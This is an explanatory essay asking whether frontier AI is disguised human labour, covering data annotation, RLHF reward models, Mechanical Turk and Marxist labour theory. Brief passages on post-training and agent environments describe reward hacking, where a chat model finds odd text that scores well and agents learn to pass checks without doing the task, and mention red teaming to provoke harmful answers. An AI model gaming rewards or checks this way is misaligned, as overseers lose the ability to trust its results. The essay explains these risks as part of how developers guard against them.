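# Is frontier AI a disguised labour process? Compute, data annotation and the people behind automated results

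## What does it mean to call AI a disguised labour process?

To call AI a "disguised labour process" is to argue that much of what companies present as automation is human work. In Marx and later sociology, a labour process is the organised activity in which people use tools to turn materials into a product, and the term also covers who controls that activity. The argument now centres on frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day. Critics point out that the people behind these models include those who write, label and check data, those who make the hardware, and some who themselves do tasks credited to a machine.

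Antonio Casilli, a sociologist in Paris whose team has interviewed data workers for six years, said in Democracy Now!'s *Exploited Data Workers in the Global South* (August 2026) that AI companies keep these workers "purposely hidden" because they are "the secret ingredient of AI itself". He said they train the models, verify the answers and sometimes take the machine's place. Rani and Williams (2026), who work at the UN's International Labour Organization, call autonomous intelligence a "convenient fiction" in *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy*. Banerjee and Hamza, in *The invisible labour behind 'intelligent' machines*, use "ghost work" for the repetitive tasks behind systems that their sellers market as automated. A plainer name for most of this is data work, meaning paid human tasks that produce, label, rank or check data for AI systems.

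Critics gained an example on 30 September 2026, when Amazon closed Mechanical Turk, a website where businesses had paid people for small online tasks since 2005. Krista Pawloski started there in 2008, tagging photographs with keywords during maternity leave, and it became her full-time job. Her clients used pseudonyms, but after saying "Hey Google" into a microphone 72 times in a day, she was fairly sure that one of them was Google. In *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race*, published by In These Times, she wrote that there is nothing "artificial" about AI because people like her made it possible. Her account is good evidence that people did this work and that some of it went into training AI. It does not show whether anyone could have built the systems without that work, or whether today's models still need it.

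### The chess machine and its namesake

Amazon named Mechanical Turk after a hoax. In 1770 Wolfgang von Kempelen showed the Austrian court a life-sized figure in Ottoman dress, seated at a cabinet, that seemed to play strong chess on its own. Before each game he opened the cabinet doors to show the audience clockwork. A chess master hid inside, on a seat that slid out of view as the doors opened. Magnets under the board showed him his opponent's moves, and he moved the figure's arm with levers. The machine toured for decades before a fire destroyed it in 1854.

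Edgar Allan Poe guessed in 1836 that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, held a man, partly because it sometimes lost and he thought a real machine never would. He was right about the man, but real chess programs lose too. Mistakes and brilliance in the output are both poor evidence of a hidden person, so someone has to examine how the output is produced.

IEEE Spectrum's *Mechanical Turk Revisited* recounts that around 2000 Amazon's catalogue had tens of thousands of duplicate listings, and that its engineers gave up on writing software to remove them. A manager, Venky Harinarayan, patented a system that split such jobs into small tasks and sent them to people over the internet. Jeff Bezos turned it into a service for other companies and called it "artificial artificial intelligence".

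Two Amazon employees, Jeff Barr and Luis Felipe Cabrera, described how the service worked in ACM Queue, a magazine for programmers. A client's software posted a question, such as whether a picture contained a dog, at a price of one cent or more. Five workers might answer it separately, and the client could accept the result once three agreed. The software sent the question and received the answer just as it would with any other computer. Barr and Cabrera wrote that the service offered "a mechanical front to conceal, or abstract" the people answering the questions.

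That "or" joins two different things, because Kempelen deceived his audience about whether a person was there, while Amazon told its buyers what they were buying. The home page that carried Amazon's closure notice still advertised "a global, on-demand, 24x7 workforce". But buyers did not deal with the workers as people, since the site showed the workers as numbers. A buyer's own customers might never learn that people were involved.

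The question about the dog can also serve two purposes. A shopping app might send a customer's photograph to five strangers and return their verdict. A developer might instead collect a million such verdicts and train a program on them, so that it can sort the next photograph without human help. The worker does the same task for the same cent in both cases, but only the app resembles Kempelen's cabinet, because people are doing its work while the customer waits.

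### What goes into a frontier model

Four inputs matter most. The first is compute, the processing power of specialised chips, which developers measure in operations, hours of chip use or money. Training a frontier model takes far more arithmetic than people could do by hand, so calling AI disguised labour cannot sensibly mean that people secretly do the calculations.

The second input is raw text, which includes web pages, books, code and other writing that people mostly produced for their own purposes. The third is data annotation, the part of data work that attaches labels, ratings, corrections or example answers to data. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) gives the case of a model learning to write autopsy reports, for which workers must first sort and annotate thousands of examples. The last input is research staff, the engineers and scientists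 who design the model and run the experiments. Rani and Williams call them "algorithmic workers" and contrast their pay and prestige with those of data workers.

Developers combine these inputs in stages, which overlap in practice. In the first stage, pre-training, developers and data workers collect, clean and filter raw text, and the model learns to predict the next fragment of it, adjusting billions of internal numbers whenever its prediction is wrong. This stage uses a great deal of compute and data. The resulting model can continue a passage fluently but does not yet work well as an assistant.

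Post-training shapes the model with examples, ratings and rewards. The model may learn to imitate example answers written by people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people rank several answers to the same question and training moves the model towards the kind they prefer. Developers also use verifiable rewards, which are signals a program can check, such as a passed test or a correct number. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment, notes that some of these methods involve large amounts of human labour for the initial labelling. Gains in ability come increasingly from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. That could mean that either human ratings or automatic checks matter more than they used to.

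Developers then evaluate the model, though they also test it throughout the process. They give it problems with known answers, have people or other models grade its open-ended work, and look for dangerous behaviour. If the results are bad, they train it further.

Once deployed, the model answers users, and each answer uses more compute. The developer monitors and updates the model and may collect material for the next round of training. A person could also be answering in the model's place, which is hard for users to tell.

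### Five claims inside one charge

The critics' charge contains at least five claims, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

The dependence claim is that developers cannot build or improve frontier models without large amounts of paid human work. This is true of nearly any manufactured product if engineers' work counts, so the claim is worth testing only for data work. The cleanest test would be to train two models in the same way, except that only one gets paid human examples and ratings. If the model without them turned out about as good, the claim would fail. Developers' budgets are weaker evidence. If a firm keeps buying human data when it has a cheaper automatic substitute, it presumably finds that the substitute doesn't work as well.

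The answer may well differ by subject. A program can check whether code runs, but no comparable check exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them") (科技迷M, 2026) reports that this is why AI companies have paid billions for professionals to write down what good work looks like.

The stand-in claim is that people do the work at the moment when a company says a machine is doing it. We can test this by taking the people away and seeing what still works or, failing that, by getting records of how often a person stepped in. Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain*, an essay from a year inside a robotics laboratory, describes a clear case in which a humanoid robot hugged a speaker on stage while an operator in a headset, out of the audience's view, controlled its every movement. The essay also counts the months of repairs and failed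 attempts before another task, taking the cap off a bottle, as part of the same "performance". Those months were real and uncredited work, but if the robot then opened the bottle by itself, nobody stood in for it. Many systems fall between these two cases. The driverless-car company Waymo, for example, has remote staff who help when a car meets a situation it cannot resolve, so it is more useful to know how often they help and what they do.

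The stored-labour claim is that compute and training text are past human labour in another form. Nobody disputes that people wrote the text and built the chips. How much work went in can be measured by tracing wages through the price of a chip and estimating what it would cost to pay people to write the text again. The claim would be much weaker if wages turned out to be a small part of what a chip costs, or if models learned just as well from machine-written text. But someone would still have to decide whether work that ended years ago should count as work going on now, which no measurement can settle.

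The size claim is that the hidden workforce is very large, often put at hundreds of millions of people. Confirming it would take surveys that use a narrow definition of data work, identify who has done any recently, and count people who work on several platforms only once. Casilli himself puts the number above 160 million but says he is "a bit suspicious" of the usual World Bank estimates, which cover online gig work of every kind. Cunyan Ma, a student who is mapping the industry, says in Brown University's *Brown student maps the hidden global labor powering AI* (2026) that most of what is known about data workers comes from anecdotal reports. Such reports can describe working conditions very well, but they cannot give a total.

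The last claim, concealment, is that companies deliberately keep this work out of sight. Because this is a claim about motive, the best evidence would be internal documents, or contracts with more secrecy than any business reason requires. Non-disclosure agreements are common, and Casilli lists several reasons for them: to protect unreleased products from competitors, to hide the workers, to stop them from coordinating their answers and spoiling the data, and to keep them from organising. An agreement alone doesn't show which of these reasons applies. It also matters what is hidden and from whom. 科技迷M describes a writer, under the pseudonym Katya, who produced training data through the company Mercor and never learned whose model it was for. That hid the client from the worker, which is different from hiding the worker from the public, although one can help the other.

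Some of these claims can be true while others are false. Kempelen's chess machine fully fits the stand-in and concealment claims, because a person hidden inside chose its moves. If a developer could not do without its annotators but named them all in its published papers, the dependence claim would be true of it and the concealment claim false. If every annotator resigned, models already trained would still answer questions, so the stand-in claim would be false of them even if the dependence claim were true. And if automatic checks replaced all paid ratings, the dependence claim would be false, though people would still have written the training text.

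### People, hours and money

Disputes about scale are often disputes about units. Researchers can count the people who did some work, the hours they worked, or the money that changed hands. A headcount gives an occasional worker the same weight as someone who does nothing else. To correct for that, researchers convert hours into full-time equivalents:

full-time equivalents = (people × average hours each) ÷ hours in one full-time job

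If a full-time year is 2,000 hours and the average worker puts in 20 hours a year, or about 23 minutes a week, the headcount is a hundred times the full-time equivalent. Three hypothetical workforces show how much it matters whether we count workers or full-time equivalents.

| Invented workforce | People | Hours each per year | Total hours | Full-time equivalents | Pay per hour | Wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
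| Occasional workers on a task website | 100,000 | 20 | 2,000,000 | 1,000 | $2 | $4 million |
| Annotators in an office | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000,000 | 1,000 | $2 | $4 million |
| Part-time specialists | 10,000 | 40 | 400,000 | 200 | $50 | $20 million |

The website has far more workers than the office, but both supply the same amount of labour. The specialists work a fifth of the hours and cost five times as much. A critic could accurately say that 100,000 people worked on the website's data, and a sceptic could just as accurately say that their work amounts to 1,000 jobs.

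Real workforces contain all these patterns. *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (Kauffman, 2026) reports that more than 500,000 people once signed up to Mechanical Turk. That figure counts registrations, so it includes both people like Krystal Kauffman, who relied on the site as a full-time job, and people who opened an account and stopped using it. Rani and Williams report that data workers surveyed by the International Labour Organization in India and Kenya in 2022–23 averaged over 40 hours a week, so for them headcount and full-time equivalent are nearly the same. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes how some of the people who train current models hold full-time jobs elsewhere and do this work in their off-hours. Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, which is a better figure than registrations but does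 not show how many hours they work. Katya's first project there stopped after two days. If she had never taken another, she would have been one person in a yearly headcount and, at eight hours a day, less than a hundredth of a full-time worker.

Measuring chips and labour in money makes them comparable, but developers spend more on labour than workers receive because intermediaries take a share. In its early years, Mechanical Turk charged clients 10 per cent on top of what they paid workers.

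Some critics distrust any common scale for people and machines. At a 2026 summit in New Delhi, a delegate challenged OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about AI's electricity use, and Altman replied that training a human also takes a lot of energy. Banerjee and Hamza object that the comparison judges a person and a rack of servers by the same standard of efficiency. Measuring labour by its cost raises a similar worry, because two million hours at $2 an hour cost less than 400,000 hours at $50. A low wage bill can mean that people did little of the work, or that they did a lot of it for very little pay.

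## What do people do when a model is built and run?

People who do data work for language models mostly sort material, judge it or write it. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) calls these tasks labelling, evaluation and production. One worker might mark hateful passages in web pages, another might choose the better of two chatbot answers, and a third might write the answer the chatbot should have given. Developers need these tasks at different stages, and some matter much more now than in 2022.

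### Filtering text and writing examples

Software does nearly all the filtering of pre-training text, because there is too much for people to read. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta's model was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which are fragments of text averaging roughly three-quarters of a word. At 250 words a minute, reading them once would take 50,000 people a full-time year. People choose the software's rules and label samples of text for it to learn from. Meta's team tried to leave out sites with a lot of personal information and gave extra weight to the most factual sources. Speaking to a Spanish government committee, the sociologist Casilli listed content filtering as a job in its own right, in which workers flag or remove problematic material before it can influence a model (Spain Expert Committee on Democracy at Work, *Hearing Report*, 2025).

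After pre-training, someone has to show the model what an answer looks like. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They were hired through Upwork, a freelancing website, and Scale AI, a data company. InstructGPT started as GPT-3, which had only been pre-trained. Few GPT-3 users typed instructions, so the contractors had to invent some before writing the answers.

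The training set had about 13,000 prompts (requests to the model) with answers. This took less writing than it might seem, because the researchers made several examples from a single instruction, and half of the answers to the contractors' own prompts were 18 tokens or shorter.

Meta's annotators wrote 27,540 examples for Llama 2, including a poem about the first ten chemical elements and a polite refusal to insult someone. The team had millions of examples from other sources but got better results without them. It stopped collecting written examples after comparing 180 of the human answers with the model's and finding, to its surprise, that the model's were often as good. It then put more of its annotation effort into ranking answers.

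### How rankings train a model

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. A contractor picks answer *a*, which is to blot the stain, rinse it in cold water and soak it in detergent, over answer *b*, which is to use a hot tumble dryer. The dryer would set the stain.

That settles one pair. To judge other answers, the developer trains a reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, *r*. The number means nothing alone, but the gap between two of them gives the probability that a person will prefer one answer to the other:

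P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Equal scores give 50 per cent, a gap of 1.1 gives 75 per cent and a gap of 2 gives 88 per cent. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change these percentages.

Early in training the reward model may have our pair the wrong way round. Training adjusts its internal numbers to make the contractor's choice more probable, and the less probable that choice was, the harder the push. The quantity it tries to reduce, the loss, is −ln P. The scores here are invented:

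| | r(a) | r(b) | Gap | P(a preferred) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 43% | 0.85 |
| After training | 1.4 | −0.6 | 2.0 | 88% | 0.13 |

A reward model trained on one pair of answers could memorise which one the contractor preferred. But it uses the same internal numbers to score every answer, so training on thousands of pairs adjusts those numbers to favour whatever the preferred answers have in common. The model can then score answers no contractor has seen, such as advice about coffee on a carpet.

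Now the chat model practises. It writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The danger is that the chat model finds strange text that happens to score well. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for straying from the model they had trained on written examples:

reward = r(answer) − 0.02 × ln(probability under the new model ÷ probability under the old model)

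For example, an answer of 100 tokens might score 1.7. If the new model is 1.65 times as likely as the old one to choose each token, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities for the whole answer is about 50. The penalty is then 1.0, which reduces the score to 0.7.

InstructGPT's training used a modest set of human judgements to produce a larger number of automated scores. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, most of which came from OpenAI's customers, for a total of somewhere between 130,000 and 300,000 answers. Ranking is efficient because ordering nine answers settles up to 36 pairs at once. OpenAI then used one reward model, trained on these rankings, to train chat models of three sizes, scoring 256,000 new answers for each. This produced 768,000 scores with no further human labelling, and the team could have produced as many more as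 its compute allowed.

Those scores reproduced human judgement imperfectly. The contractors agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time. Reward models trained on some contractors' choices predicted other contractors' choices 70 per cent of the time, against 50 for a coin toss. Touvron and colleagues found that models and annotators agreed less often on close calls. Meta's reward model for helpfulness picked the same answer as the annotator 81 per cent of the time when the annotator thought one answer significantly better, but only 55 per cent when the difference was negligible. Harvey and colleagues add that agreement doesn't prove quality, since annotators can all misread an instruction in the same way. A reward model trained on their choices would learn the same mistake.

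A reward model's scores can also become less accurate as the chat model changes. As Llama 2 improved, it wrote answers unlike the ones its reward model had learned from, and Meta's researchers warned that accuracy can drop quickly when this happens. So they collected new comparisons every week, using the latest versions of the chat model. For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, chose between two answers and rated how much better the chosen one was. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in total, and the reward model was still improving with more data. A reward model can score any number of answers, but the developer may have to keep paying people for new comparisons to correct it.

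### Problems, practice environments and workflows

Verifiable rewards need no reward model of this kind, but somebody still has to set the problem. For a programming exercise, a person might describe what the code should do and write 20 tests for it. The model can then attempt the exercise a thousand times while a program runs the tests. Most of the human work is finding a problem that is hard but solvable and making sure that a wrong solution can't pass.

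When no program can check the answer, a specialist can write a grading rubric. A rubric for a financial analysis might give two points for using the right year's accounts and three for noticing a large debt that falls due soon. A second model, or a person, checks the answer against each item, and the total becomes the reward. The rubric applies to every later attempt at the same task, so a lawyer who writes one helps to judge more answers than a lawyer who ranks two memos.

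Agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating software, also need an environment to train in. Training one on a real shop's refund system would be reckless, so engineers build a copy with invented customers and orders. Other people write tasks for it, such as refunding one damaged item from an order of three, and a check that the right amount reached the right customer. They also look for ways to pass the check without doing the task, because an agent may learn to use those instead.

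People can also show an agent how to do a job by doing it themselves. An accountant might reconcile a month's invoices while software records the screen, clicks and typing. A developer can train a model to imitate the recorded work, or use the recording to work out which steps a practice environment should contain.

### Attacking, testing and moderating

In red teaming, people try to make a model misbehave so that the developer can fix the weakness. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) describes how the AI company Anthropic had crowdworkers provoke harmful answers from an early model and then choose the more harmful of two answers. Meta's annotators did similar work for Llama 2, and in 35 per cent of their safety comparisons both answers were unsafe.

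Evaluation often uses the same people and the same kind of judgement as training. The InstructGPT contractors rated models both during and after training. Their instructions prioritised helpfulness during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final tests. Members of the public also evaluate models. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a website where users compare two models' answers and vote for one. By January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users. The voters were unpaid, so this was not data work.

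Content moderation goes on after release, when workers review material that users or models produce. Software handles part of it, but it needs people to supply examples of each new kind of abuse. After the attacks of 2015 and 2016 alarmed the platforms' clients, one moderator in France spent several weeks watching terrorist videos for 30 hours a week.

### Trainers, verifiers and imitators

Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020) interviewed that moderator and other workers in France for *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator*. They also surveyed workers on Foule Factory, a French task website, and received 908 complete responses. Their typology sorts workers by what they contribute to an AI system.

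Trainers produce or annotate data for a system to learn from. One trainer, an unemployed 25-year-old, drew circles around tomatoes in photographs of salads and could not see the point, since everyone knows what a tomato is. Another worker on the same task understood that it was for a nutrition app.

Verifiers check what a working system produces. For six months, one transcriber listened to short recordings of people talking to a virtual assistant and corrected the software's transcripts. The users did not know she was listening.

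Imitators do the task themselves while the customer believes a machine is doing it. Only their work supports the claim that people stand in for the machine. A later section covers such cases.

Tubaro and colleagues acknowledge that these roles overlap. The transcriber's corrections went back to engineers to help them improve the assistant, so she was training it as well as checking it. If she had corrected each request before the assistant replied, she would have come close to imitating it. The overlap is routine in RLHF, because a person who ranks a chatbot's answers is both checking its output and producing its training data.

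They also conclude that AI will always need this kind of work. Their interviews are good evidence that these roles existed, but weaker evidence that they will always be needed. They expected the need to be permanent from the start and said they were not strictly testing this. They argued partly that reinforcement learning suited only narrow fields such as games, but developers now use it widely for code and mathematics. RLHF is also reinforcement learning, but it created a large new demand for human judgement, so on this point their prediction held up better than the reason they gave for it.

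### From crowdworkers to specialists

Developers were hiring educated annotators before ChatGPT existed. For *WebGPT* (2021), a system that answers questions using a web browser, OpenAI used 56 contractors, most of whom had at least an undergraduate degree. It paid them by the hour, and five of them produced about half the data. The researchers noted the conventional wisdom that labelling tasks should be quick and repeatable, but saw no straightforward way to break theirs into much simpler pieces.

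Other teams still relied on a broader crowd. According to Chalkidis, Anthropic's researchers began their 2022 project mainly with American workers from Mechanical Turk and did not select them by the quality of their labels. The researchers hoped a variety of opinions would be useful.

Untrained annotators become less useful as models improve. Almost anyone can see that putting a wine-stained shirt in a tumble dryer is bad advice. But if two tax memos are fluent and one misstates the law, most people will have to guess which is better, and the reward model will be trained on their guesses. Image labelling had already changed in a similar way. Once software could tell a dog from another animal, clients wanted more detailed labels. Tubaro and colleagues report higher prices for more detailed work: a cent or two for putting an image in a category, less than ten cents for drawing boxes around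 objects, and a few dollars for assigning every pixel to an object.

The professionals on Mercor and the people who train models in their off-hours belong to this newer market, which has not replaced the older one. Matching people to tasks seems to be a problem. In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 American data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, 87 per cent said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Among those with a target time for each task, more than half felt it was often too short for accurate work. The survey is too small to show how common the problem is across the industry, but it gives reason to doubt that tasks meant for experts always reach them.

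### What developers disclose now

OpenAI thanked contract annotators by name in the acknowledgements of *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), describing their data as "essential for training the models in this paper". This is close to the case imagined earlier, in which a developer depends on its annotators and says so.

Recent documents give much less detail. Chalkidis compared what five companies had published about six families of models, up to GPT-5 in August 2025. The early papers on three of the families, OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama, were detailed, but later documents gave less detail or none. Anthropic's report on Claude 3 says that outside platforms manage its data workers, who choose preferred answers, evaluate outputs and test for safety weaknesses. The Claude 4 report contains a similar statement. Chalkidis found no figures for how much human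 feedback went into either model, and found nothing in the GPT-5 documents about how OpenAI used human data, if it used any.

Secrecy is one explanation, but he thinks others fit better. Companies now fill their reports with descriptions of new capabilities, their methods for collecting human feedback may not have changed enough to be worth describing, and models supply more of the data (discussed in a later section).

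A wider comparison also found little openness. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, including some on new human-generated data and the instructions given to data workers. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though some of that fall may be because the researchers revised the indicators and added companies. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al., 2025) had already listed data labour among the subjects on which most or all developers were opaque.

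A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. The trade publication PYMNTS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both list human-generated data as a category, but neither names a dataset. The law firm Goodwin (2026) thinks the companies wrote these summaries to comply with the law without revealing trade secrets. The summaries do not include how many people produced the human data or how long it took them.

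### Could developers have managed without them?

Ouyang and colleagues came close to testing the dependence claim. Besides training GPT-3 on their contractors' work, they trained it on two public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples from each. On requests from OpenAI's customers, the two models trained on public data won 27 and 30 per cent of the time against a model trained only on the 13,000 written examples. The full InstructGPT, which was also trained on the rankings, beat them 78 and 79 per cent of the time. A version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters also beat the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

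Paid contractors judged these comparisons, and the test requests resembled the ones in InstructGPT's training data, which gave it an advantage. A separate group of contractors who had produced no training data gave similar verdicts, so the result was not just the first group preferring its own style. People had made the public collections too, so the comparison shows that in 2022 a small amount of work made to order was more useful than a large stock of existing material. It doesn't show that a useful assistant was impossible without the contractors, though OpenAI did need somebody to write those first instructions, because its users had not done so.

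By the following year, Meta had found that it could manage with fewer written answers but wanted more and more comparisons. Within a single project, human work had become easier to replace in one task and more valuable in another. This is a good reason to distrust answers to the dependence claim that treat all data work alike.

There is also some evidence against the claim. Wan and colleagues note that in 2024 several companies said they used no human labour to create training data. If that is right, not every developer needs to pay annotators. But these companies could still benefit from annotation that someone else paid for. Meta trained Llama 2's reward models on its own comparisons and on others from datasets published by OpenAI and Anthropic, and a smaller developer could rely on such datasets entirely.

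The public record does not establish whether the newest models depend on paid human judgments. Anthropic's statements are good evidence that people were still being paid to choose between answers for Claude 4 in 2025, but not that the model would have been worse without their choices.

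## Does depending on human work make AI a labour process?

Even if the newest models turn out to need paid human judgements, critics would still need an argument that a machine that depends on people's work is really those people working. Most of them take that argument from Karl Marx or from writers who built on him. Marx is an awkward source for it, though, because he thought that automatic machinery really did replace workers.

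### Marx on work and machines

In *Capital Volume One*, Marx divides the labour process into the work itself, the material people work on, and the instruments they use. He thought human work was distinctive because the worker has the result in mind beforehand. A bee may build better than many architects, but the architect imagines the building first. A capitalist who hires the worker also controls the work and owns the product.

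On this definition, a labour process is an activity that ends in a product, and one process's product can be another's material or instrument. An encyclopedia article is its writers' product and a developer's raw material. The model trained on it is the developer's product and an instrument for the lawyer who drafts contracts with it. Marx thought that while people use a thing, it is "a matter of utter indifference" that earlier labour made it. They tend to remember the maker when something goes wrong, as the owner of a blunt knife thinks of the cutler. Similarly, a user who gets a confident wrong answer about tax from a chatbot may well wonder who trained it.

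The stored-labour claim comes from Marx, who called machinery "objectified labour", meaning past work fixed in a physical object. But in *The Fragment on Machines*, he also described an automatic factory where the machine has the skill and strength, and the workers supervise it and guard against interruptions. He wrote that production there "has ceased to be a labour process" in the sense of a process that labour governs. He still thought direct labour was indispensable, but subordinate to science and machinery. So the fact that a factory can't run without workers doesn't show that their labour governs production.

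The Fragment comes from notebooks Marx wrote in 1857–58, and *Marx against Marx*, a critical reading of it, finds it out of step with the main line of his thought. Critics of AI could reasonably prefer *Capital*, but it doesn't help them much here, because the worker in its chapter on machinery is also a "mere appendage" to equipment that is already there.

That chapter does contain a useful test for whether a machine saves labour or only moves it elsewhere. If building a machine takes as much labour as the machine saves, Marx wrote, the result is nothing but a "transposition of labour". Using figures from an 1858 lecture, he calculated that spinning 366 pounds of cotton took 150 hours of labour on powered machines and 27,000 hours on spinning wheels. The 150 hours exclude the work of building the machines, but that work was spread over a great many batches, so it would have had to be enormous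 to cancel the saving.

Marx also held that machines create no new value and only pass on the value of the labour that went into them. It does not follow that people must secretly be doing the machine's task. In Marx's accounting, a spinning machine creates no value even though it does nearly all of the spinning. Kirk makes that inference in *The Fetish of Autonomy*, a recent and full statement of the critics' case, when he warns against attributing "value or generative capacity" to AI, as if these were the same thing. Most economists reject Marx's theory of value, but even a reader who accepts it can accept that the model wrote the contract.

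### From the worker's head to the tape

In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Braverman moved the question from who made the machine to who controls the work. He began with Frederick Taylor, an American engineer who wanted managers to collect what skilled workers knew and turn it into instructions. Taylor experimented with metal cutting for 26 years, changing one of twelve factors at a time. His machinists then had to follow instructions based on the results instead of using their own judgement.

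Numerical control, which engineers demonstrated in 1952, went further by guiding the cutting tool with a punched tape. One person at a desk planned every cut, another punched the tape, and a third tended the machine. One company surveyed reported that training someone to make the same parts by conventional methods cost about twelve times as much.

The parallel with data work is close. A specialist who writes a grading rubric, or lets software record how she reconciles invoices, supplies knowledge that the developer can keep using without her. Braverman's account partly supports both sides. He insisted that the planning office and the shop floor remained parts of one labour process, so a critic can count an annotator in Nairobi and an engineer in San Francisco as fellow workers even if they never meet. But he also thought that the tape made skilled machinists obsolete, not that it hid their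 labour.

The philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli traces the same pattern back to Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century designer of mechanical computers. His lecture *Vectors for Workers* (2025), which extends his book *The Eye of the Master* (2023), recounts how the French mathematician Gaspard de Prony divided up the calculation of logarithm tables by the method of differences. In a table of squares, for example, the gaps between 1, 4, 9 and 16 are 3, 5 and 7, each 2 larger than the one before. The next gap must be 9, so the next square is 25. Anyone who can add can extend this table without knowing how to multiply. Babbage realised that a machine could do the additions, and he designed the Difference Engine to do them.

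Pasquinelli draws from cases like this the general thesis that people first divide up a job and then design machines that copy the division. Marx likewise argued in the *Grundrisse*, the notebooks that contain the Fragment, that dividing work makes each operation more mechanical, until a mechanism can take the worker's place. Pasquinelli argues that machine learning automates the designing too, which he calls "the automation of automation". Training picks up the patterns from records of what people have done, so engineers don't have to study each job and build a device to imitate it.

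This is a theory of where a machine's design comes from, and the machine could still run by itself once built. Pasquinelli nonetheless concludes that AI is "never autonomous", because it needs fresh material from living people. He points to model collapse, the decline in quality when developers train models on other models' output. That may be a reason to want new human writing, but most people who write are not doing paid data work. He also said that language models were increasingly struggling because of model collapse, but they have become much more capable since.

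### The people around the machine

Other writers start from the workers. *Automation and Heteromation* (Nardi and Ekbia, 2017) uses "heteromation" for low-paid or unpaid computer-mediated work that supports machines and their owners. Ekbia and Nardi's earlier *Heteromation and its (dis)contents* contrasts automation, which pushes people out of a system, with heteromation, which brings them back to do critical tasks that the system can't do without them. At a self-service checkout, for example, the shop replaces a paid cashier with a machine and an unpaid customer.

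Heteromation includes work done by customers, who are not hidden, so it covers cases that talk of hidden workers leaves out. But its definition depends on pay. It excludes a lawyer who earns a good fee for writing rubrics, though a developer may need her more than it ever needed a low-paid image tagger, and it includes someone who reviews a restaurant for nothing, though no machine would stop without the review. The concept is therefore better at identifying people who may be getting a bad deal than work that a machine needs. *Artificial intelligence as heteromation* (Nemer and Sobral, 2025) applies it to the low-paid annotators, moderators and fact-checkers behind current AI, who may be both getting a bad deal and doing work that the machine needs.

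Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri's book *Ghost Work* (2019) gave these workers their best-known name. It also argues that as software takes over some tasks, it creates new ones just beyond what it can do. In image labelling, for example, clients who no longer needed people to recognise dogs began asking them to label every pixel. The argument explains why automating one task need not reduce the demand for workers. It is also hard to refute, because its defenders can treat any fall in demand as a pause before the next set of tasks.

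Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI* (2021) covers mines, power supplies and warehouses as well as data work. Casilli, whose book *Waiting for Robots* appeared in English in 2025, extends the argument to users. He told the Spain Expert Committee on Democracy at Work that data work lies on a continuum from delivery and taxi apps, through remote annotation, to unpaid tasks such as captchas. In *Feeding the Machine* (2024), James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant follow annotators, engineers, data-centre technicians, artists and others through one supply chain. They call AI an "extraction machine" because it takes in these workers' labour and turns it into profit for a few companies.

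These writers disagree about whose work counts, and a wider definition doesn't always help the critics. If miners and restaurant reviewers count, AI certainly depends on labour, but so do ordinary products such as bicycles. They also disagree about whether automation ever happens. Casilli's title alludes to *Waiting for Godot*, and he treats full automation as a promise that companies keep postponing. Pasquinelli accepts that machines take over work and asks how they become able to do it.

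### The argument step by step

None of these writers sets out the full argument in quite this form, but their work supports something like it:

1. Nobody can build or improve a frontier model without human work.
2. AI companies control that work and own what it produces.
3. The model's abilities come from that work.
4. The companies present those abilities as the machine's own.
5. If a product's abilities come from work that a company controls, then the product in use is really those workers' labour.
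6. So AI is a labour process presented as a machine.

The first premise is true of human work in general. For paid data work it is still open, at least for the newest models.

The second is true of annotators, who follow a client's instructions and give up what they produce, but not of most people who wrote the training text. No AI company told them what to write, and many of them still own the copyright. Hoang Minh (2026), in *From Machinery to Social Reproduction*, draws on feminist theory to argue that AI also depends on care, communication and emotional life, which companies capture as data. Perhaps it does, but no company directs people's private conversations the way a manager directs a shift.

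The first two premises are therefore true of different people. Models plainly needed the world's writing, which AI companies did not control. The companies do control annotation, but it isn't clear that they still need it. Both premises are true of engineers, but they are also true of the engineers behind any other complicated machine.

As for the third premise, a reward model trained on contractors' choices gets its preferences from the contractors. Whether people also supply the ability is less clear when a developer uses verifiable rewards. A programmer who writes 20 tests for a program may never have thought of the solution that the model finds. In terms of Marx's example, she would then have a purpose in mind but no picture of the building. Kirk writes that a model appears intelligent "only because" thousands of people have already evaluated and shaped its outputs, but this leaves out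 what the model learned from raw text before any annotator saw its answers.

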